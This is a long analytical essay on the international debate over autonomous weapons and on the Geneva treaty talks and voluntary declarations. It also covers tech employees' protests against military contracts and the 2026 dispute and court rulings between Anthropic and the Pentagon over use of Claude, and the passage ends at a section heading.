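The opposing governments' main legal argument is that existing law is enough. The law of war already applies to every weapon, and most of the countries concerned accept a duty to check that new weapons can comply. They argue that using a machine that can't comply is already illegal, and that a new treaty would take lawful weapons away from armies that might spare civilians with them. Russia has also argued that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and the United States would rather let each country set its own controls.

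This position is coherent, but states wrote specific rules for landmines and blinding lasers even though general rules already covered both. General rules leave each army to judge its own weapons. The Red Cross, for example, reads existing law as requiring a commander to foresee every strike a weapon might make, and the Pentagon evidently reads it less strictly. A treaty could settle which reading is right, which is presumably one reason some governments don't want one.

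Nobody has agreed what an autonomous weapon is, which is another argument against starting treaty talks, but negotiators usually settle definitions during the talks. The definition of a cluster munition was among the most contested points of the talks that produced the ban on them. The September text also shows that governments can agree on a working description when they have to. Governments reasonably want to know what they would be giving up before they commit, since a broad definition might catch missile defences that ships have relied on for decades, and a narrow one might cover nothing that exists. But waiting for a definition before negotiating gives anybody who doesn't want a treaty a reason to keep disputing the definition.

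The hardest argument to answer is that rivals would cheat, because a software change could make a legal drone illegal without inspectors noticing. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the general problem a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. Each country would prefer that nobody had the weapons, but would rather have them than be the only one without them.

Supporters can reply that states ban weapons even when they can't fully verify compliance, as they did with biological weapons, though the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then ran an enormous secret programme. It seems more useful to ask how much an honest country would lose if others cheated. It may still lose fairly little by giving up weapons that hunt people, because few armies depend on them. But it could lose a great deal by giving up drones that can find vehicles despite jamming, which is a good reason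 to keep those drones legal, as the campaign now proposes.

### Promises without a treaty

Governments that dislike binding rules have offered voluntary ones. At The Hague in February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed. Endorsing countries promise legal reviews, thorough testing, training for operators, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Russia and China have not endorsed it. The first version also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this from the revised text that other governments endorsed that November.

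The declaration came out at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed that summit's call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul the following year, China did not endorse a more detailed blueprint. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries present signed the summit's commitment, and the United States and China did not sign. Tsagas notes in *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* that the commitment recommended risk assessments and robust testing before armies adopt AI.

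So voluntary rules have not kept the support of the great powers either, but they have the advantage of covering more. REAIM covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks leave out.

### Agenda, vocabulary and conduct

Campaigners' clearest achievement is putting autonomous weapons on the agenda. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who ran the 2013 opinion poll on these weapons, studied in her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes* why activists take up some causes and ignore others that seem equally deserving. She found that a few large, well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Their staff consider how serious a problem is, who else is working on it, whether it fits what their organisation already does, and whether they can win. Autonomous weapons were one of her cases. Noel Sharkey and his colleagues had argued against them for years with little effect,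 but the weapons became a diplomatic issue soon after Human Rights Watch took up the cause.

If Carpenter is right, scientists mattered at the beginning mainly because they persuaded one important organisation. The famous open letters can't have put the subject on the CCW's agenda, since the first appeared in July 2015, after the Geneva talks had begun, but they may have helped keep it there. Governments might also have taken up the subject without any campaign, because the Pentagon was writing its directive while Human Rights Watch was writing its report. But a directive is an internal matter, and it's hard to see which government would have proposed international talks in 2013 if nobody had been asking for them.

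Campaigners have also influenced how diplomats talk. A small British organisation called Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments adopted it. The United States never did, which is why the rolling text awkwardly combined "control" and "judgment". The two-part structure of the negotiations is also close to the campaign's own. But governments can use the same words and still disagree, since one that supports human control can mean only that an officer decides to launch the weapon.

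There is little evidence that the campaign has changed what armies do. No government is known to have cancelled an autonomous weapon because of it, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. The best evidence of an effect is that manufacturers and armed forces deny using these weapons against people. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, for example, did so after the outcry over Libya. Companies don't usually deny their products' abilities unless those abilities have become embarrassing. Embarrassment may have delayed some weapons, though nobody can measure the delay.

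The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think the campaign's strategy was partly wrong. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), they compare the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, whose methods it borrowed. Landmine campaigners could show a simple object and the people it had maimed. Blinding lasers were easy to picture, frightening, and of little use to armies. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so it has no typical shape and leaves no typical wound. It is also potentially of high military value. The slogan "killer robots" gave the public an image, but one that came from films.

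Rosert and Sauer also think that campaigners relied too heavily on the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because engineers might build machines that can. They recommended putting more weight on human dignity, asking for a positive duty to keep people in control, and looking for a forum other than the CCW. The campaign has since done much of this, though it hasn't abandoned the CCW talks in Geneva. It is unclear whether better tactics would have produced a treaty. The dignity argument is popular with the public, but the governments that said no in November were worried about losing wars, and a change of message is unlikely to have reassured them.

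### Leaving the CCW

States that want a treaty can write one outside the CCW. They did so with landmines, after a CCW conference in 1996 produced only restrictions. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 did. When CCW members failed to agree on cluster munitions, Norway started separate talks in February 2007, and states adopted a treaty in May 2008. In both cases a group of willing governments set a deadline, accepted that some countries would stay away, and allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

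Campaigners can answer the American proposal for five years of talks by pointing to the cluster munitions treaty, which took 15 months in 2007 and 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told The Guardian that 15 months would be enough this time too. Campaigners could also seek a treaty through the General Assembly, which can adopt one without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within days.

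The drawback is that military powers stay out. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. Countries do sometimes follow a treaty they haven't joined. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991. But its restraint ended when the weapons looked useful in Ukraine's war, and it gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

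A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to start than the landmine treaty was. Most landmine producers could be shamed or persuaded, and many joined. The leading makers and users of autonomous weapons include the governments that resisted in Geneva, as well as Ukraine, which is unlikely to give up weapons that Russia keeps. Without them, a treaty would mostly bind countries that neither build these weapons nor plan to. It could still set a standard, discourage banks and parts suppliers in member countries from helping to make the weapons, and make it harder for allies outside the treaty to ask members for help. France and Germany would be important members, but they were already backing away from a purely binding text in November and might not want a treaty that their American ally rejects.

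Løvold concludes that states serious about these weapons will have to act outside the CCW. Fortune (2021) reported a similar view after the review conference of December 2021, that the conference's failure might be the best opportunity in years for effective international action. Five years later the same governments were still meeting in Geneva, and the mandate they accepted in November gives the hesitant ones a reason to wait until 2028.

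## What happened when tech employees opposed military contracts?

Tech employees have rarely made a company give up military work. Their biggest success came in 2018, when Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google withdrew the promise in February 2025. In April 2026, Google signed a new Pentagon deal on the same day its employees protested against it.

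### Wiener and Parnas

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, acted on his own when he refused a request from a researcher at an aircraft company that was developing guided missiles. The researcher wanted a paper Wiener had written for the government during World War II. In his reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He knew the company could get the paper elsewhere, but he published his letter so that other scientists could think about what they would do.

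Fenwick's column *Pure Science* (1947), in a Trotskyist newspaper, called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility". According to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), Wiener gave up all Defense Department funding, and two military-funded laboratories became the American centres of the field he had founded. He was wrong to think that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home, since armies now use them to shoot down other missiles.

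In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He resigned that June. Parnas had no objection to weapons and had advised the US Navy's research laboratory since 1972, but he argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody could ever trust the software.

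His argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If the load on a bridge rises slightly, the stress on it rises slightly too, so an engineer who tests a few loads can trust the ones in between. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can work in a million situations and fail in the next because of one mistake. It also has far too many possible states to test them all.

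Programmers usually find faults by using the software, then fix them. Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But a missile shield would get its first realistic test in a nuclear war, against warheads and decoys whose behaviour the enemy had chosen. The war might be over before anyone could correct a fault.

Other experts disagreed. Charles Seitz, who sat on the same panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). That December the panel concluded that the software was feasible if designers let the parts of the system work more independently. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which Californian computer scientists had founded over the danger of nuclear war, helped publicize the dispute. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* describes a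 debate about it at MIT that the national press covered.

The United States never built the shield Reagan had described. Parnas deserves little of the credit, since the plan also had problems with physics and cost, and the Cold War ended. But he had given a reason for his opposition that supporters of the military could accept. He told Peace Magazine in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) that he had quit because he felt the public was being misled.

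### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped the Pentagon's Project Maven train software to recognise objects such as vehicles and people in the footage and mark them for an analyst to examine. This made Maven a decision-support system, and Google told its staff that the work was for "non-offensive" purposes. Many were not reassured, because an analyst who confirms that a marked object is an enemy vehicle may be choosing a target.

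In spring 2018, Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that roughly 4,000 people signed, just under 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen resigned.

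On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published its AI principles, in which it said it would not build AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

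This was less than the employees had asked for. Google could have argued that even Maven complied, because the principal purpose of software that sorts video isn't to injure anyone. But the principles influenced later decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications.

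Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $480 million, later raised to about $1.3 billion. The employees had ended Google's part in the project, which was all many of them wanted. Those who had hoped to keep AI out of targeting failed, since the US military went on to use Maven in the war with Iran.

### Microsoft's headset

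Microsoft's employees tried the same approach in February 2019. The company had won a $479 million army contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The army wanted soldiers to detect, decide and fight faster than their enemies. More than 50 employees, and later a few hundred, signed a letter objecting to "increased lethality" as a goal. They complained that engineers who thought they were helping architects and surgeons had ended up working on a weapon.

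Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected the employees' letter within days, saying the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Employees who disliked a project could ask to move to another. In 2021 the army expanded the programme to as much as $21.9 billion over ten years, but soldiers testing the headset suffered headaches and nausea. Microsoft gave up the programme in 2025, as the employees had wanted, but their letter had little to do with the decision. The arms company Anduril took over the programme.

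### The Israeli contracts

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. That October about 400 of their employees anonymously called on the companies to withdraw. Google said the contract did not cover sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The war in Gaza made the dispute much more bitter. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed about 50 people, some of whom said they had only watched. Amazon suspended and later dismissed an engineer who had protested in 2025. Neither company is known to have changed the contract.

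Microsoft also fired employees who had protested, including two who organised a vigil for Palestinians in October 2024 and two who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations in April 2025. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian and its partners in Israel revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

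In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services because mass surveillance of civilians broke its terms. It kept its other business with the Israeli military. The company credited the journalists, and it's hard to say how much the employees contributed. Their protests may have made the reporting harder to ignore, but a year of protests had not led Microsoft to do this before the reporting appeared. The surveillance may have continued, since the unit reportedly moved its data and planned to use Amazon instead.

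Employees of Google DeepMind had a special reason to object. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, its founders obtained a promise that its AI would not be used for military purposes or weapons. In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed an internal letter about reports that Google was selling AI to armed forces. They asked managers to investigate, cut off military users and set up a body to prevent such sales in future. According to Time, which revealed the letter in August, managers pointed to Google's existing policies and did none of these things.

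### Google drops its pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the weapons and surveillance prohibitions from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. Google would now ask whether each project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its risks, instead of listing forbidden applications.

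According to Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Hassabis later told employees that the principles had not changed. Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon deal, reasonably objects that deleting a list of forbidden uses is a change. Google still turns down some work case by case. In February 2026, for example, it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. But employees can no longer point to a published rule when they think a project should stop.

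### The letter of April 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models on classified networks. Some Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their employers to refuse. Turner sent a petition with about 250 names to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could replace a hundred engineers but not Dean. He also wrote a 25-page plan for a review body that would advise on military contracts. Google would have to report to its AI staff whenever it overruled the body. Hassabis passed the plan to two senior policy staff, but Turner never heard their verdict.

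On Monday, April 27, more than 580 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. The signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They wrote in the letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They asked for a complete refusal because classified networks have no connection to the outside, which leaves Google unable to see how its models are used there or notice a breach of its conditions.

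Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract includes a statement that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Beatrice Nolan reports that legal experts told her this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The number of signatures later grew to about 1,000.

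Dean left in August. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave up running DeepMind the same day and became its chairman. Turner welcomes Dean's departure as consistent with the pledge but says there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal caused it. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over military contracts. She had joined to make electricity grids more efficient, and she objected to technology that makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also published her employment contract, which forbade her to disparage DeepMind for the rest of her life. DeepMind reportedly now plans to amend that clause.

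### The union campaign in London

DeepMind's employees in London are trying to follow their protest with lasting union representation. On November 12 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that they applied after talks about voluntary recognition failed. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

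The union organisers at DeepMind want employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that automates killing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports managers' reply that a recognised union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The managers are probably right about what they could be forced to discuss, because British law limits compulsory recognition to those subjects. The union could still ask for more, and a strike by people who are hard to replace would be expensive. But British law protects strikes over working conditions, not over a company's choice of customers, so the employees would probably have to demand a right to refuse assignments instead of an end to the contract.

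American tech employees have less union support. Only 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs in the United States belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all workers. Anyone at Alphabet can join the Alphabet Workers Union, but it has no right to negotiate for employees.

### Why did Maven turn out differently?

| Protest | Effect on the contract | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
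| Google, Maven, 2018 | Google let it expire in 2019 | Ban on AI for weapons, which lasted six years and eight months |
| Microsoft, army headset, 2019 | None | None |
| Google and Amazon, Nimbus, from 2021 | None known | None known |
| Google DeepMind, military customers, 2024 | None | None |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024–25 | One unit lost some services | Enforcement of existing terms |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | None | None |

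The usual explanation is the labour market. Technology companies were competing for engineers in 2018, but they have since dismissed tens of thousands and hope to replace more with AI. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that this has weakened employees, and that Google also closed many of the internal mailing lists on which they had organised. The number of signatures fits this explanation, since 1,000 people are about 0.5% of Alphabet's present workforce. But the labour market does not explain why DeepMind's researchers failed, because they are among the most sought-after employees in the world and, according to Steinhorn, the laboratory hasn't laid anyone off in years.

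Executives' opinions seem to matter more than employees' objections. Nadella had already decided to supply the American military before his employees objected, and a few hundred signatures did not change his mind. Google's leaders were less certain in 2018. By 2025 Hassabis, who had signed the pledge against autonomous weapons, was arguing that AI companies had to help democracies. The rest of the industry had moved in the same direction. In June 2025 four technology executives, including senior managers from Meta and OpenAI, became US Army reserve officers.

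Defence revenue only partly explains Google's decisions. Maven was worth about $9 million to Google at first. Executives hoped it might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been under 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. The Pentagon contract that Google won in July 2025 was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.05% of Alphabet's revenue that year. Google could afford to lose either contract, but by 2026 refusing had become riskier, because the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military business for refusing similar terms, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted.

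Both partial successes also involved one identifiable use of a company's technology. Google's employees could say exactly what Maven did, and the journalists had evidence of whose calls Unit 8200 was storing. Protesters have nothing so specific to object to when a contract provides general access to a model on a secret network, and they probably never will. Two cases support only a tentative conclusion, but they suggest that employees lose much of their influence when they can't find out what a customer is doing.

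The Maven protest still had some effect eight years later. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from the project in 2018 and because its researchers had backed Anthropic in court. The hesitation did not last, but it suggests that a protest can make a company a less attractive supplier even after its policy has changed.

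### The case for taking the contracts

Many people in the industry and the armed forces think these protests were wrong. Robert Work, who set up Maven when he was deputy defense secretary, argued that its analysis of drone video might save soldiers and civilians from attack. General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking American officer, complained in 2018 that some technology companies would work in China but not with their own country's military. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the United States would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon.

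The protesters do not speak for all their colleagues. More than 95% of Google's employees did not sign the Maven letter. In 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 American AI professionals, and about three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded research. They were more willing to help with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. The survey is old, though, and its sample was small.

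Employees who oppose military contracts can't stop a government from arming itself. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Google on Maven. This weakens the democratic argument against these employees, which is that voters elect a government to decide how to defend them and nobody elected the engineers. Soldiers' right to AI software also doesn't oblige any particular programmer to write it. The argument would be stronger if every capable company refused at once, which has never been close to happening.

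Defenders of the contracts also say that refusing leaves the work to less careful suppliers. That may be true of Maven, though nobody can know whether Google would have built a safer version than Palantir did. A careful supplier makes a difference only if it keeps some influence over how the customer uses its product. Google gave up most of that influence in the 2026 contract, so it can be careful only in how it builds the model. Turner argues that even if the United States needs autonomous weapons to defend democracy, Google could have supplied AI for missile defence and refused other uses.

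## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts in early 2026 because it would not let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also declared the company a risk to national security under two separate laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are permissible. Anthropic's competitors meanwhile signed contracts that mention the same two subjects but restrict the Pentagon much less.

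### What each side wanted

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest public record of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its public terms, and allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance with those terms in place.

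In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons depended on how reliable the technology was. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude could not yet do this work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also offered to help with research that might make such weapons reliable enough. The objection to surveillance was closer to one of principle. Amodei argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which engineers could perhaps fix, but also that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency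 can often legally buy records of a person's movements and purchases, and a model could combine such records for millions of people, a problem that greater accuracy would make worse.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in lawful operations. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

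The two sides fought over uses that neither was publicly proposing, which makes sense only if they were arguing about who decides how the software is used. The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't stop to ask whether a contract covers it, and "mass surveillance" has no precise boundary. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do.

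### From the January order to the March designation

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. Another dispute was developing at about the same time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, about the model's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation.

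Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential.

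Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then ordered military contractors, suppliers and partners not to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. The American strikes on Iran began the following day, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system.

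The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He complained that the company had insisted on limits beyond the law, sought an "approval role" in operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He later explained that the approval role referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had said the Pentagon could call to request an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but to a general it may have sounded like having to ask permission.

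On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He probably did not think he was dealing with a saboteur.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of February 27. Sam Altman had told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also said its contract protected three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

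OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Critics pointed out that this may forbid very little. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its directive, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, though this doesn't help much if those rules already permit the weapon.

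The original surveillance clause was so weak that OpenAI renegotiated it within days, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further agreement to use it. Critics still worried about the word "intentionally", because an agency that collects Americans' messages while spying on foreigners can say it did so by accident.

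OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than on these words. Its models run only in data centres, with safety filters that OpenAI operates, and some of its engineers have clearance to see how the military uses them. Keeping the models off the weapons does limit their use, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a data centre. But it would not stop a model used at a headquarters from choosing a list of targets and sending it to the drones before launch.

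OpenAI has more control than Anthropic had in one respect. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the military, so its restrictions depended on promises that the Pentagon refused to make. Google obtained the least of the three, because the wording on both subjects in its April contract does not appear to bind the Pentagon.

### The employees and their letter

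The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared in the last days before the deadline. The signatories, who worked at Google and OpenAI, wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 300 Google employees and about 60 from OpenAI had signed by February 27. Within days, nearly 1,000 people had signed, most of them from Google.

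The employees had understood the problem. If all the leading companies had refused, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or use weaker models. But xAI had accepted the terms before the letter appeared, and OpenAI signed an agreement on the night of the deadline. The plan required every company to refuse, and the employees could not commit their employers to doing so.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on March 7. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected mainly that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. She did not oppose all military work. The renegotiation that week suggests she was right that the deal was rushed.

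More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in court, which was unusual because their employers were its rivals and stood to gain from its exclusion. They filed a brief in San Francisco on March 9, and OpenAI and Google employees filed one in Washington on March 13, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They argued that if the Pentagon was unhappy with its contract, it could have cancelled it and bought from a competitor. They also said that while no law governs these uses of AI, the limits developers set are an important safeguard.

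### Fourteen Catholic scholars

Outsiders supported Anthropic for different reasons. The list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows 15 on the company's side and one, by Thayer, on the government's. The filers supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade associations, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. This last group argued that using a security law to punish a company for displeasing the Pentagon's leaders would weaken the armed forces, which depend on the rule of law and on reliable suppliers.

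Most of the coalition's members could join without having an opinion on autonomous weapons, because the legal question was only whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing its terms. Although the coalition is impressive as a defence of contractors, it is weak evidence that its members agree machines should not kill.

Fourteen Catholic moral theologians and ethicists addressed autonomous weapons in a brief filed in March. Pope Leo's encyclical was still two months away, so they relied on earlier Catholic teaching. They argued that a decision to take a life requires moral judgment, which a machine does not have, and that Anthropic's refusal was therefore consistent with the Church's teaching. They also appealed to human dignity on the question of surveillance.

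The scholars and Anthropic wanted the same thing from the court, but for different reasons, which would divide them if Claude improved. If tests in 2029 showed that a new model could tell soldiers from civilians better than any infantry company, Anthropic's stated reason for refusing would be gone, and Amodei has said that such weapons may prove critical for national defense. The scholars would still object, and might file a brief against Anthropic. For now, Anthropic's objection is more useful in a negotiation, because a general who thinks dignity has no place in targeting may still care whether the software works.

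The scholars have held the same position since. In October they joined Panetta and former national security officials in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, and the government appealed. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

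| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | August 27, against the Pentagon | September 25, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon punish its speech? | Yes | No |
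| Did it need to give notice first? | Yes | Not when it had to act quickly |

Part of this disagreement comes from the laws themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. On free speech, though, the two courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same events.

Lin thought the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She pointed to Hegseth's complaints about its "arrogance", to Michael's email of March 4, and to later talks between the government and Anthropic about using its powerful new model, Mythos. The National Security Agency and others reportedly began to use it. She also found that the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door. Anthropic can't change a model or switch it off after delivering it. She accepted that the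 Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting regulation of AI. That explains why the Pentagon ended the relationship, but it explains less well why it added a security designation, since Michael's own memo lists hostility in the press among the things that had increased the risk. Anthropic would probably have lost its contract for the refusal alone, but Lin's account seems to better explain the Pentagon's further actions.

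### Katsas and Henderson on the word "manipulate"

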